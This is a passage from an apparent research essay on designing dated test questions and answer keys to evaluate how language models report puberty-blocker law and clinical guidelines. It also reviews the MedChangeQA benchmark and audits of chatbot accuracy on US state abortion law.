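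The second answer key needs a qualification. In January the inspector general's office had promised not to exclude any provider until Kasubhai ruled on the states' motion or 30 days had passed since the hearing on it, whichever came first. A model that answers "yes, immediately" overlooks that promise, and one that answers "no, the declaration was only an opinion" repeats one side's argument in court. The question asks what HHS could do and had done. The key doesn't cover how likely HHS was to act, because seven justices who had read the same record disagreed about how seriously to take the threat.

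By July the answer to the third question was "yes" under the hospital's policy but "no" based on what patients could get. The test should therefore ask separately whether the policy allowed the treatment and whether any of the hospital's doctors were providing it. Questions about the British rules needed the same separation between what NHS England's exception permitted and whether any new patient received the drug.

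If a parent in Aurora had asked a chatbot on 1 March 2026, "Can my child get this?", a bare "yes" would have been right about the law but wrong about the hospital. A bare "no", though correct about the hospital, could easily have led the parent to think that Colorado had banned the treatment. The true answer also depended on insurance. John McHugh, another lawyer for the families, told reporters in June that children on Medicaid had nowhere else to go, which suggests that some with private insurance did. No single answer key covers the law, the hospital and insurance, so a grader who marked either reply right or wrong would be guessing at what the reply meant. If the test includes the question, the grader has to mark each claim in the reply against its own answer key.

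### Labelling proposals, declarations and orders

Even careful people mislabel these acts. Englert worried about ordering the hospital to violate "federal law", but the Colorado Supreme Court pointed out that the declaration was not federal law. Baptist News Global attributed the Colorado lawsuit to the "new rules" that HHS had proposed, although the hospital had acted in response to the declaration and its own referral. Fox News called the declaration a "proposal" and described the March ruling as "preliminary relief", although the ruling was the spoken version of a final judgment.

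Each federal act in the test set therefore needs four fields besides its date: what kind of act it is, who issued it, what stage it has reached, and what it does directly to a provider. As of 1 March 2026, the values for the hospital proposal would be "rule", "CMS", "proposed" and "nothing yet". A later final rule would get its own entry, with separate publication and effective dates.

A grader can use these fields to identify what is wrong with a reply. The replies below all answer the question "On 1 March 2026, was there a federal ban on puberty blockers for minors with gender dysphoria?"

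| Reply | Verdict | Error to record |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, a federal rule stops hospitals from providing them." | Wrong | Stage: CMS had only proposed a rule, about funding |
| "Yes, Kennedy's declaration made them illegal." | Wrong | Kind of act: a declaration is not a law |
| "No, a court had struck down the declaration." | Right that there was no ban, wrong reason | Date: the court did that on 18 April |
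| "No, but HHS was threatening hospitals' funding over them." | Right | None |

The first reply is never-true rather than outdated, because federal law had contained no such rule before that date. The model has treated a proposal as law. If CMS later finalises the hospital rule, the same reply to the same question could instead come from recency bias. The tester can then distinguish the two errors by asking when the rule took effect. A model that gives December 2025, the date of the proposal, has mistaken the proposal for law, while one that gives the final rule's date has applied the rule too early.

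A grader should accept different wording when the meaning is right. Oregon's attorney general calls the declaration a "directive", and "policy" or "notice" would also be acceptable. "Rule" is harder to accept because CMS proposed actual rules on the same subject in the same month, so a reader couldn't tell which one the model meant.

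## Clinical guidelines that disagree on the same date

Kennedy's declaration relied on professionally recognised standards of care, but professional bodies and governments disagree about what those standards are. Even with the date specified as 5 December 2026, the question "what does medical guidance recommend for a 14-year-old with gender dysphoria?" has several correct answers, depending on whose guidance the person asking means.

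### What the main documents recommend

The table covers six documents that a model is likely to draw on. WPATH is the World Professional Association for Transgender Health, and NHMRC is Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council.

| Document | Date and standing | Puberty blockers | Hormones under 18 | Revisions to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cass Review, final report | April 2024; independent advice to NHS England | Only in research | Possible from 16, with "extreme caution" | Interim report of 2022; later NHS England policy |
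| WPATH Standards of Care 8 | September 2022; professional guideline | An option once puberty has begun, if the patient meets the criteria | An option on similar criteria | A correction soon after publication that removed minimum ages |
| Endocrine Society guideline | 2017; professional guideline | Suggested once puberty has begun, if the patient meets the criteria | Usually from about 16, sometimes earlier | Whether a new edition has replaced it |
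| American Academy of Pediatrics policy | 2018; policy statement, not a treatment protocol | Supports access | Supports access | Reaffirmed in 2023, with a promised evidence review |
| HHS report | May 2025; evidence review, not a guideline | No formal recommendation; finds benefits very uncertain | Same | Reissued in November 2025 with peer reviews |
| NHMRC advice | November 2026; interim advice | Conditional recommendation in favour, once puberty has begun | None yet | Full guideline due in 2028 |

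The entries for the five older documents summarise widely reported positions. They are good enough for choosing questions, but writing an answer key requires consulting the original wording and checking for newer editions.

The paediatrician Hilary Cass based her conclusions on systematic reviews from the University of York. The reviews found too little reliable evidence to tell whether puberty blockers help young people with gender dysphoria in the long run. Her critics reply that she discounted existing evidence of benefit. They also say she accepted that some young people benefit, but made recommendations that prevent anyone from getting blockers.

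The HHS report, which Kennedy's declaration relied on, reviews earlier systematic reviews and argues that uncertain benefits do not justify risks such as infertility. Critics point out that HHS at first withheld the authors' names, and that President Trump had condemned the treatment in the order that commissioned the report.

WPATH argues that puberty blockers spare adolescents permanent physical changes they do not want, and that clinicians should assess each patient individually. Critics say its chapter on adolescents rests on few studies and that many of its authors provide the treatment. The Endocrine Society rated the evidence on blockers as weak but gave more weight to avoiding unwanted physical changes. Critics think some of its recommendations are stronger than that evidence supports. The American Academy of Pediatrics reasons that support and access to care protect children from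 the effects of stigma. Critics say the Academy adopted its policy without a systematic review.

The Australian advice drew on 15 studies with data from 12,756 people, according to The Queenslander's *Stricter scrutiny urged for puberty blocker treatments* (2026). NHMRC acknowledges that the evidence is of low certainty, but argues that this does not settle whether doctors should offer a treatment. It leaves the decision to the young person, their parents and their clinicians. *No evidence?*, from Gender Clinic News, a newsletter that opposes these treatments, objects that the council shifted its reasons from mental health to patients' "autonomy" and "embodiment goals", and that it ignored Finnish research on suicide and psychiatric care.

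Cass and the NHMRC both consider the evidence weak and disagree mainly about how to respond. Cass would restrict the drug to research, while the NHMRC would let patients and doctors decide case by case. A model that infers each body's recommendation from its view of the evidence will therefore get one of them wrong. The test should have separate questions on how a document rates the evidence and what it recommends.

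Reviewers can also disagree about the evidence itself. The Sax Institute's *Evidence for effective interventions for children and young people with gender dysphoria*, a review for the government of New South Wales, appears to date from February 2024, two months before Cass's final report. According to PinkNews' *Puberty blockers are ‘safe, effective and reversible’, independent study finds* (2024), the review covered 82 papers, including 17 on puberty suppression, and found the medical treatments safe, effective and reversible. The PinkNews article appeared in September, so a model relying on it might date the review after Cass's report.

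### Dates inside a guideline or review

An evidence review stops collecting studies before it is published, much as a model's training data stops before its release. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Addendum to Impact of Puberty Blockers in Gender-Dysphoric Adolescents* (2024) came out in November 2024 but covers publications from October 2023 to May 2024, so research published in August 2024 could not have affected its findings. The answer key for a review should record the last search date as well as the publication date.

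Advice can also be finished weeks before it is published. The Commission on Human Medicines (2025) finalised its report on the British puberty blocker restrictions on 13 November 2024, but the government did not publish it until 24 January 2025. For a test question dated 1 December 2024, the correct answer is yes if the question is whether the Commission had advised ministers, but no if it is whether the government had published the advice.

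Second-hand accounts often leave out corrections. *Psychological and Physical Health Outcomes Associated with Gender-Affirming Medical Care* (Croteau, Gelech and colleagues, 2025) says that both WPATH and the Endocrine Society recommend limiting genital surgery to people aged 18 and over. That may be too broad for WPATH's corrected edition, which removed most minimum ages. The article also says that young people in England can get puberty blockers from select private clinics, but it was published in July 2025, more than a year after the emergency order closed that route to new patients. Peer review evidently missed this error, and a model could easily treat the article as a reliable source on the law.

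### Repairing a question about what experts recommend

A test question should ask what a named body's document recommended on a named date, never which treatment is right. The question "Do experts recommend puberty blockers for children with gender dysphoria?" is too vague, because someone could defend "yes" by citing WPATH or "no" by citing Cass. "Children" includes those who have not started puberty, for whom none of these documents recommends blockers. "Recommend" could mean advice to treat most patients or advice to consider treating some.

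A question avoids most of these problems if it names a body and a date, as in "On 5 December 2026, what did the NHMRC's advice on puberty suppressants recommend for people under 18 with gender incongruence?" Its answer key needs some fields that the key for a question about a statute does not.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | NHMRC's advice on puberty suppressants for under-18s, November 2026 edition |
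| Status on the as-of date | Interim advice, open for public consultation; not legally binding |
| Recommendation | Clinicians can consider blockers for a young person who wants them, has begun puberty, has gender incongruence and is suitable after assessment |
| Strength | Conditional |
| Certainty of evidence | Low overall, very low for some outcomes |
| Validity period | From 16 November 2026; NHMRC plans to leave it online until the full guideline appears in 2028 |

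NHMRC released the advice at 1 pm Canberra time on 16 November, which was the evening of the 15th in New York, so questions should avoid both dates. The consultation closes on 18 January 2027, but NHMRC does not plan to replace the advice then. Unless that plan changes, it would be wrong to answer in February 2027 that the advice has expired.

The strength field comes from GRADE, a method that rates the certainty of evidence and the strength of a recommendation separately. QNews' *Australia's peak medical research body backs puberty blockers for trans youth* lists GRADE's five types of recommendation: strong or conditional in favour, strong or conditional against, and conditional for either option. Not every document uses this scale, so an answer key should quote Cass's own words on hormones instead of translating "extreme caution" into a GRADE category.

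Summaries from either side can add or remove a condition. QNews's opening sentence limits the recommendation to young people "with gender dysphoria", but the advice covers gender incongruence with or without distress. An answer key based on that sentence would mark a correct answer wrong. The advice also treats a team of several professions as desirable but not required. Gender Clinic News quotes a passage from it stating that a lack of such services should not delay or prevent care, and The Queenslander reports the same.

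Questions about evidence need to name an outcome, because the certainty of the evidence varies by outcome. According to Gender Clinic News, the council rated the evidence on gender dysphoria and suicidality as very low certainty, but rated the evidence that blockers put girls into a "menopause-like state" as high certainty. *NHMRC interim advice says puberty blockers can remain an option*, published by the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that the reviewers found no eligible evidence on fertility or fractures. This account needs checking against the advice. If it is right, a model's answer that "the council found no effect on fertility" would be wrong, because the reviewers had no eligible evidence from which to judge the effect.

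The repaired question works best alongside the same question about Cass's final report and the HHS report, for which the correct answers are "only in research" and "it made no formal recommendation", respectively. A model that gives the NHMRC's answer to all three may have learned the Australian advice, but it is not attributing recommendations to the right documents.

A fourth question could ask what the NHMRC recommended on hormones. On 5 December 2026 it had not yet recommended anything, because that advice is due with the full guideline. Australian clinics did have other guidance. *Responding to the Cass Review Recommendations 2024* (2024), from AusPATH, Australia's professional association for trans health, says that all the country's paediatric gender services follow a national standard of care. Gender Clinic News' *High-risk meds* calls this standard a low-quality guideline that the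 Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne issued in 2018, but agrees that clinics across the country use it. A grader should accept either name for the document.

Guidance without legal force can still influence a court. *High-risk meds* describes a Queensland panel that expected the new NHMRC guideline to affect how judges define a reasonable standard of care, so it would be wrong to call the advice legally irrelevant just because it is not binding.

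### "Major medical organisations support this care"

Models and campaigners often make this claim, but a grader can't check it without knowing which organisations it refers to, what they support, and when. Opposing a ban is different from recommending a treatment. Croteau and colleagues list the Canadian Medical Association and the Canadian Paediatric Society among the groups that objected to Alberta's restrictions in 2024, but those objections don't show which treatment the groups would recommend for a particular 14-year-old.

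The test set should replace the claim with a dated list. Each entry should give the organisation, its document, the publication date, the treatments covered, and whether the organisation recommends the treatment, opposes a ban or has endorsed someone else's guideline. The list also needs a rule for which organisations count as "major", such as only national associations above a stated number of members, so that whoever writes it can't determine the answer by choosing which organisations to include.

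The same list should include dissenting positions. The Australian Doctors' Federation's *Stop the NHMRC review and follow the UK* (26 November 2025) called for every Australian state to ban blockers, hormones and surgery for under-18s. The federation's position should be listed even though the federation might not count as major under a rule based on size. A model that said "all Australian doctors' groups support this care" would be wrong whichever rule the test used.

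The organisations behind a guideline can also disagree among themselves. Gender Clinic News' *Guidelines in the balance* reports that two psychiatrists resigned from the group writing Germany's guideline, and that the German psychiatric society, the DGPPN, registered a detailed dissent. This is an opponent's account, so the dates and wording should come from the guideline and the society. If the account is accurate, an entry listing every participating society as a supporter would misstate the DGPPN's position.

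Similar names can cause errors too. The American College of Pediatricians, which Croteau and colleagues cite among the critics of this care, is much smaller than the American Academy of Pediatrics, which supports it. A question about each would show whether a model's answers confuse the two.

The claim then becomes several answerable questions, such as "On 1 December 2025, had the Australian Doctors' Federation called for a ban on puberty blockers for under-18s?" When a reply uses the original phrase, the grader should record which organisations it names and mark each against the list. If the reply names none, the grader can mark the claim as unsupported without deciding whether it is true.

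### One legal question in three vocabularies

Publications described the same NHMRC advice very differently in their headlines. The Queenslander ran "Stricter scrutiny urged", QNews wrote that the council "backs puberty blockers", and Gender Clinic News ran "No evidence? No worries!" A person who asks a chatbot about the law may use the vocabulary of whichever articles they read, but the model's factual answer should not depend on that vocabulary.

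In a wording test, the model answers the same question phrased in the language of supporters, opponents and the statute. The example below uses Tennessee's ban, and the correct answer to every version is "no".

| Vocabulary | Question |
|---|---|
| Supporters | On 5 December 2024, could a doctor in Nashville lawfully start a transgender 15-year-old on puberty blockers as gender-affirming care? |
| Opponents | On 5 December 2024, could a doctor in Nashville lawfully start a gender-confused 15-year-old on puberty blockers as a sex-rejecting procedure? |
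| Statute | On 5 December 2024, could a doctor in Nashville lawfully start a 15-year-old on puberty blockers so that the minor could live as an identity inconsistent with the minor's sex? |

"Gender-confused" is the Australian Doctors' Federation's term, and "sex-rejecting procedures" comes from HHS. The statute's wording isn't neutral either, since the legislators who wrote it wanted to prohibit the treatment. A law protecting the treatment would probably use terms closer to those its supporters use.

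All three versions must keep the drug, age, place, date and purpose the same. "Could a doctor in Nashville provide gender-affirming care?" would not be a fair supporters' version, because "gender-affirming care" can include counselling, which Tennessee's ban does not cover. A model might answer yes because it took the phrase to include counselling.

Models can also give different answers to an identical question, so the tester should ask each version several times, perhaps ten. Let *W* be the share of pairs of replies to the same wording that give different factual answers, and *B* the share of pairs from two different wordings that do. The wording effect is then:

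Wording effect = *B* − *W*

This can look smaller than it is. Suppose that a model answers "no" with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under another, and that *W* is averaged over the two. Then:

*B* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

*W* = *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

*B* − *W* = (*p* − *q*)²

If the model correctly answers "no" 90% of the time in the statute's vocabulary and 70% in the opponents', *B* is 34% and *W* is 30%. The effect is only 4 points, even though accuracy differs by 20 points. The tester should therefore also report accuracy for each vocabulary, which shows the size and direction of any change.

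Almost any rewording might change some answers, so each question should have two plain paraphrases, such as "begin treating" in place of "start", to show how much answers vary from rewording alone. Only variation beyond that is evidence that the loaded terms affect the answers.

The grader should see only the factual answer extracted from each reply, not the question, because the grader's reaction to the question's vocabulary could affect the marks. A change of tone or an added crisis helpline number does not count as a different answer. It may be worth recording, but it doesn't affect whether the model reported the law correctly.

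### Having opponents check the same answer key

Test writers may not notice when their wording favours one side. Each answer key about a guideline should therefore go to at least two reviewers, one who supports these treatments for minors and one who opposes them. Each reviewer should work alone from the original document, mark the key as right, wrong or ambiguous, and cite a passage. The reviewers are checking what the document recommends, so they don't need to agree on whether it is good advice.

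Reviewers on opposing sides might catch an answer key that includes only half of the NHMRC's finding on suicidality. Gender Clinic News quotes the advice as saying that blockers "may reduce suicidality behaviours, but the evidence is very uncertain". The first half alone would suit supporters, and the second would suit opponents. *Australia's Top Medical Research Body Says Puberty Blockers May Improve Health Outcomes* (baum, 2026), published in a newsletter that supports access, puts the possible benefit in its headline without the uncertainty. An opposing reviewer would probably object to an answer key that did the same, so the key should require both halves.

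When the reviewers disagree about an answer key, its author should first look for wording that both accept as a description of the text. If there is none, the question should not count towards the score, and the published test set should include both reviewers' objections. The test set should also give the share of answer keys that the reviewers agreed on before discussion. A low share would suggest that the questions ask for judgements as well as facts.

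Reviewers should declare their affiliations and past public statements, as members of the NHMRC's guideline committee had to declare their interests. Publishing reviewers' names is harder to justify. The council withheld the names of the four committee members with lived experience of gender services to protect their safety and privacy. A test set could also withhold names and publish each reviewer's position and qualifications, though readers would then have to trust those descriptions.

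Two reviewers can't represent every view, and they may share a mistaken belief about what a document says. The requirement to cite a passage reduces that risk.

### MedChangeQA: medical verdicts that changed

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested whether models' answers to medical questions reflect changes in the evidence. They collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. Cochrane reviews are systematic reviews of medical evidence, and their authors often update them. GPT-4o-mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", producing 16,501 questions across medicine.

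Reviewers had revisited 1,535 of the research questions, and the verdict changed in 512 cases. In 2011, for example, a review found too little evidence to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, an update had concluded that they may reduce the risk. These 512 questions make up MedChangeQA, and two annotators checked every verdict by hand.

The researchers asked eight models for a verdict without giving them any documents, then compared the answers with both the previous verdict and the latest one. They used the macro-averaged F1 score. For each verdict, F1 combines precision *P* (how often the model is right when it gives that verdict) with recall *R* (how many of the questions with that verdict it finds):

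F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The macro average is the mean of the three F1 scores. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | F1, previous verdicts | F1, latest verdicts | Difference | Answers matching the previous verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 | 35.4% |
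| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 | 37.1% |

The differences for OLMo and BioMistral are recalculated from the two F1 columns, because the published values, +2.9 and −1.5, don't match them.

Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. The table supports this less strongly than it may appear to. Random guesses would match the previous verdict a third of the time, and Llama and OLMo matched it slightly less often. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match it on 46% of the questions without remembering any old reviews, because that was the previous verdict for 237 of the 512 questions. The table shows most clearly that every model was close to guessing on questions whose verdict had changed.

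Other evidence in the study makes the explanation more plausible. On the full set of questions, average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year, although the models' training data ran into 2023. OLMo's training data is public, and older reviews appear in it more often than newer ones. The researchers also read many of the models' explanations, which often cited reviews that were years old.

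The *MedChangeQA* results are dated, since the models tested came out between August 2023 and January 2025 and none is among today's strongest. Later work has also overstated the finding. *Asking For An Old Friend* says performance "declines sharply" when a question needs an up-to-date verdict, but the largest fall in the table is 4.8 points, and two models did better on the latest verdicts.

Giving five of the models the abstract of the first PubMed search result raised their scores against the latest verdicts by 3 to 16 points, but even the best then scored only 42.2%. The researchers did not limit the search to the newest review, so some models may have read an older study or one on a slightly different question.

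*MedREQAL* (2024), an earlier dataset from the same research group, showed that the models it tested struggled to conclude that there was not enough evidence to answer a question. This is a problem for using the three-verdict format with guidelines, because both Cass and the NHMRC reached that kind of conclusion about blockers. A model with this weakness could misreport either of them as finding that the drugs work or that they don't.

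The questions in MedChangeQA also have no date. For example, the answer key for "Does long-term antibiotic use help prevent recurrent urinary tract infections in children?" assumes that the latest review is right. If the question were "What did the 2011 Cochrane review conclude about this?", no later review could change the answer. A test set on gender medicine could adapt the design by asking what each named edition of a guideline says, then which edition was current on a given date. If a model answers the first questions correctly but gets the last one wrong, its problem is with dates rather than the guidelines' contents.

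## An audit of chatbots on abortion law in fifty US states

MedChangeQA covers medical evidence, which does not vary from place to place. The closest precedent for the legal questions concerns abortion law, which has differed greatly between US states since the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022. It has also changed often since then, through statutes, court rulings and public votes.

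### A pilot in three states

In *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, Encarnación and Metaxa tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on abortion law in three states. Alabama bans abortion, Pennsylvania allows it until 24 weeks with many conditions, and New Jersey sets no limit. The researchers based six questions on Reddit posts and asked each model every question three times per state. They also asked four of the questions in a form that allowed only 1 for yes or 0 for no. This produced 108 long replies and 72 yes-or-no replies.

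The chatbots gave the most wrong answers about New Jersey in both formats. One ChatGPT reply wrongly said that New Jersey law requires a 24-hour wait. Across the three states, 34% of the long replies included something false or misleading, and 45% left out relevant rules. Only 19% of the sets of three repeated replies were consistent, but the researchers used a strict measure, counting a set as inconsistent even if only the cited sources differed. Hedging appeared in 11% of replies and advice to consult a professional in 76%, so designers of a scoring scheme have to decide how to score such phrases.

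The yes-or-no scores are harder to interpret. Three of the four questions asked about waiting periods for a "DC", or dilation and curettage, which doctors perform for abortions and for other reasons. Only one of the three specified an abortion. If the answer depended on the reason, the researchers marked both "yes" and "no" as wrong. Under that rule, a model that always answered "yes" would score 50% in Pennsylvania, the same score the pilot reports there. It would score zero in New Jersey, because all four questions asked about restrictions and the state has none. The pilot's ranking of the states could therefore reflect a tendency to answer "yes" as much as knowledge of the law.

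### The fifty-state results

Metaxa's lab presented an audit of chatbots on abortion law in all 50 states at a computing conference, ACM FAccT, in 2026. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), Metaxa puts average accuracy at about 78%, ranging from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont. Metaxa also estimates that over 1.3 million people could be getting wrong information at any given time. The lab based this estimate on national pregnancy data, which can't show who uses a chatbot, so it is presumably the number of people who would be misled if they asked.

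An analysis notebook posted online gives more detail, including the code and tables for a 50-state audit. It is an unreviewed draft, and nobody has confirmed who wrote it. It probably comes from an early stage of the same project, because it also ranks North Dakota worst and Vermont best, but it covers models from OpenAI and Google, whereas Metaxa mentions ChatGPT and Claude. Where the figures differ, the published ones are preferable.

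The replies in the notebook date from March and April 2025. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to each question three times with web search on and three times with it off. The response counts imply 124 scored questions per state, split very unevenly among four subjects. The table gives the notebook's accuracy for each subject, with the totals for the last column calculated from the rest.

| Subject | Questions per state | Correct with search | Correct without search |
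|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion after sexual assault | 80 | 71.3% | 69.4% |
| Abortion at a given stage of pregnancy | 40 | 77.2% | 77.0% |
| Telemedicine | 2 | 65.5% | 82.5% |
| Travel to another state | 2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| All | 124 | 73.5% | 72.5% |

Search made little difference to overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on telemedicine by 17 points. There were only two telemedicine questions per state, so one badly worded question could account for much of that drop. The notebook does not explain the drop, but a German experiment described later tests one way search can reduce accuracy. On every subject, the chatbots answered questions beginning "Can I" more accurately than those beginning "Is it".

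Accuracy differed most between states. With search on, the models were right 60.2% of the time in the states that the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, classes as "most restrictive", and 93.1% of the time in those it classes as "very protective".

The notebook's text and tables don't match in several places. For example, the text gives 64% accuracy for "Strongly Republican" states, while the table gives 53.8%. The notebook also describes scoring each question by majority vote over the three runs, but its 73.5% is an average over single replies. A majority vote would give about 75.4%. The reported margin of error, less than half a point either way, is much too small because it was calculated as if tens of thousands of replies about the same 50 sets of laws were independent.

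### A lean towards "yes" or towards "legal"

The gap between restrictive and protective states suggests that the models lack information about restrictive laws, but a tendency to answer "yes" could also produce it. If every question asked "Can I get an abortion in this state?", a model that always said "yes" would do well in New Jersey and badly in Alabama without any information about either state's law.

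*CIVICS* (2024) provides some older evidence of such a tendency. Language models rated statements about social values and chose "agree" more often than "disagree", although "neutral" was the most common rating. The statements were opinions, so this is weak evidence about legal questions.

A table in the notebook almost certainly counts correct answers in a column labeled "yes". It gives "yes" as the answer to 78.1% of what it calls affirmative questions and 68.6% of negative ones, but the two "yes" counts, 15,004 and 12,344, add up to 27,348, which is exactly the number of correct replies in the whole search-enabled set. If the column is mislabeled, the table shows that the models did about ten points better on affirmative questions, but it doesn't directly measure how often they said "yes".

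The notebook's comments suggest that affirmative questions ask whether something is allowed and negative ones ask whether it is illegal. The counts imply 64 affirmative and 60 negative questions per state. If so, a model that always said "yes" would score 52% in a state where everything was legal and 48% in a state where nothing was, so this habit alone can't explain a 33-point gap.

A lean towards "legal" could. A model with that lean answers "yes" to "Can I?" and "no" to "Is it illegal?", so it is right both times in a protective state and wrong both times in a restrictive one. Suppose a model has the right rule for a share *k* of questions in every state and guesses the rest, choosing "legal" with probability *p*. Its accuracy where abortion is legal (*L*) and where it is banned (*B*) is then:

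*L* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*p*

*B* = *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *p*)

Adding the two gives *k* = *L* + *B* − 1. With the notebook's 93% and 60%, *k* is 53% and *p* is about 85%. A model that had the right rule equally often in both groups of states, and otherwise usually guessed "legal", would produce the whole gap. This is only an illustration, because even the most restrictive states allow some abortions, and a model can give a wrong rule from its training data instead of guessing.

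The notebook fits a regression that predicts whether a reply is correct from the state's policy, its politics, the model and the type of question. A second version adds whether the correct answer was "yes" and could be used to test for a lean towards "yes", but it is switched off in the code.

Balanced question pairs help distinguish wrong answers caused by these habits from those caused by ignorance. Each question needs a partner whose correct answer is the opposite, and the set needs places where the treatment was lawful and places where it was not. Glasgow and Belfast on 1 August 2024 provide both, because the ban on supplying puberty blockers to new private patients did not yet cover Northern Ireland.

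| Question about 1 August 2024 | Glasgow | Belfast |
|---|---|---|
| Could a pharmacy lawfully supply the drug to this patient? | No | Yes |
| Was it unlawful for a pharmacy to supply the drug to this patient? | Yes | No |

A model that always says "yes" gets one question right in each city. A model that always treats supply as lawful gets both right in Belfast and both wrong in Glasgow, and one that always treats it as unlawful does the reverse. A model could also produce that last result by wrongly treating the order as covering the whole United Kingdom. To tell these two causes apart, the tester needs similar sets for many places, because a habit would affect all of them, while a mistake about Northern Ireland would affect only the Belfast questions.

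The two wordings should go to the model in separate conversations, so that its first answer can't influence the second. "Was it unlawful?" is also safer than "Was it not lawful?", which would test the model's reading as well as its knowledge of the law.

### Old law, or another state's law

The OpenAI model was right only 11% of the time in North Dakota. It seems to have applied a wrong rule consistently, since random guessing or always answering "yes" would have scored about 50%.

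That rule was probably an old one. *Looking Back* (2026) lists North Dakota among 14 states with total bans in January 2024, but the notebook no longer lists it among them in spring 2025. South Dakota had a total ban on both dates, and the same model scored 82% there. A model that treated both Dakotas as states with bans would get roughly these two scores. A question writer would still need the North Dakota court record to date the change.

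The table shows the OpenAI model's seven weakest states, with South Dakota for comparison. These scores combine replies with and without search.

| State | OpenAI model | Gemini | Total ban, January 2024 | Total ban, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 11% | 48% | Yes | No |
| Wisconsin | 24% | 53% | No | No |
| West Virginia | 36% | 52% | Yes | Yes |
| Mississippi | 40% | 54% | Yes | Yes |
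| South Carolina | 41% | 51% | No, six-week ban | No, six-week ban |
| Ohio | 44% | 71% | No | No |
| Missouri | 46% | 53% | Yes | No |
| South Dakota | 82% | 50% | Yes | Yes |

Missouri also fits the outdated-law explanation. Its voters approved a right to reproductive freedom in November 2024, and the notebook's key for spring 2025 lists no total ban there. Ohio may fit too. *The Promise of Reproductive Freedom Amendments* (2025) reports that courts permanently blocked "gestational bans", which prohibit abortion after a certain stage of pregnancy, in Ohio and Arizona. The OpenAI model scored 57% in Arizona. Someone would need to check that both rulings came before the replies.

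Wisconsin had no total ban in January 2024, so an outdated answer there would have to be based on law from before then. West Virginia and Mississippi are the clearest counterexamples, because their total bans were in place on both dates and the model still did worse there than a coin toss.

A chatbot that gets a state's law wrong might have given another state's law. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) sorted wrong answers about states' income limits for public health coverage into outdated values and values that belong to other states. Other states' values made up 12.7% of Claude's responses and 19.9% of GPT's. For example, GPT gave New York's limit for infants when asked about New Mexico's. Outdated values were the main error on limits for parents, which change every year. A model could similarly confuse West Virginia's law with Virginia's, but a "yes" or "no" can't show this because many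 states share each answer. The gender-medicine test should therefore ask for the rule's name or effective date, which a grader can compare with other places' rules and with earlier versions.

Gemini scored between 46% and 55% in all 15 of the most restrictive states, whereas the OpenAI model ranged from 36% to 82%. Such uniform scores suggest random guessing or a constant "yes" more than mistakes about particular states. Repeated runs could help distinguish guessing from a constant "yes", because random guesses would differ in three out of four sets of three runs. The notebook reports disagreement in 21% of sets overall but gives no separate figure for Gemini in these states.

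The California results suggest a problem with the answer key. Guttmacher classes the state as "most protective", but both models scored under 60% there, and accuracy on the sexual assault questions was only 38%. The notebook attributes this to access in California depending on a patient's insurance. But insurance affects who pays for an abortion, not whether it is legal, so the questions or their keys may have confused law with coverage. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) also found that many apparent AI errors in a survey of state statutes were omissions in the official answer key. If two models fail in the same unexpected place, the tester should reread the statute before counting their answers as errors.

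### What carries over to youth gender medicine

The notebook's way of recording its sources is worth copying. Its answer keys come from Guttmacher pages that the Internet Archive saved on 28 and 30 April 2025, so anyone can still check what they were based on. But the replies go back to March, and a law that changed in between could have made a correct reply look wrong. In May, after the last replies, Missouri's Supreme Court issued a ruling that, according to the notebook, effectively brought the state's ban back, so the same key would have been wrong a month later. Stating a date in each question would have avoided both problems.

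The choice of states matters too. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit of six newer models on US elections, collected 400 replies per model across ten states, chosen partly for recent rule changes, pending bills and lawsuits. A gender-medicine test could also concentrate on states like Kansas and Montana, but it needs some where nothing changed, because North Dakota's 11% would be much harder to explain without South Dakota to compare it with.

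Forced answers are easy to grade, but they should not be the only format. *CIVICS* cites earlier work in which models answering political questions contradicted their own free-text replies when they had to pick from set answers. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots scoring over 90% on multiple-choice questions about the day's news lost 11–13% when they had to answer freely. A forced format also prevents a good reply to a parent in Colorado who asks "Can my child get this?", because the answer under the law differed from the answer at the hospital.

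Changes in how often a model refuses to answer are another reason to record the run date. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports a rise in GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion topics. The model refused the prompt for "History of abortion" all 100 times it was repeated, but did not refuse a prompt for "Skilled worker". An audit a few months earlier might have received answers from the same model. Nothing comparable is documented here for puberty blockers, but a tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

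The audit's accuracy figures do not apply to youth gender medicine, because they describe models from early 2025 and a subject with a far larger public record. Many abortion laws depend on the week of pregnancy, which makes it easy to generate dozens of similar questions per state. Rules on puberty blockers depend more on the patient's age, the purpose of the drug, the provider and when treatment began. If a test set copied the audit's proportions, with 120 of 124 questions on two subjects, its average score would hide mistakes about existing patients or private prescriptions.

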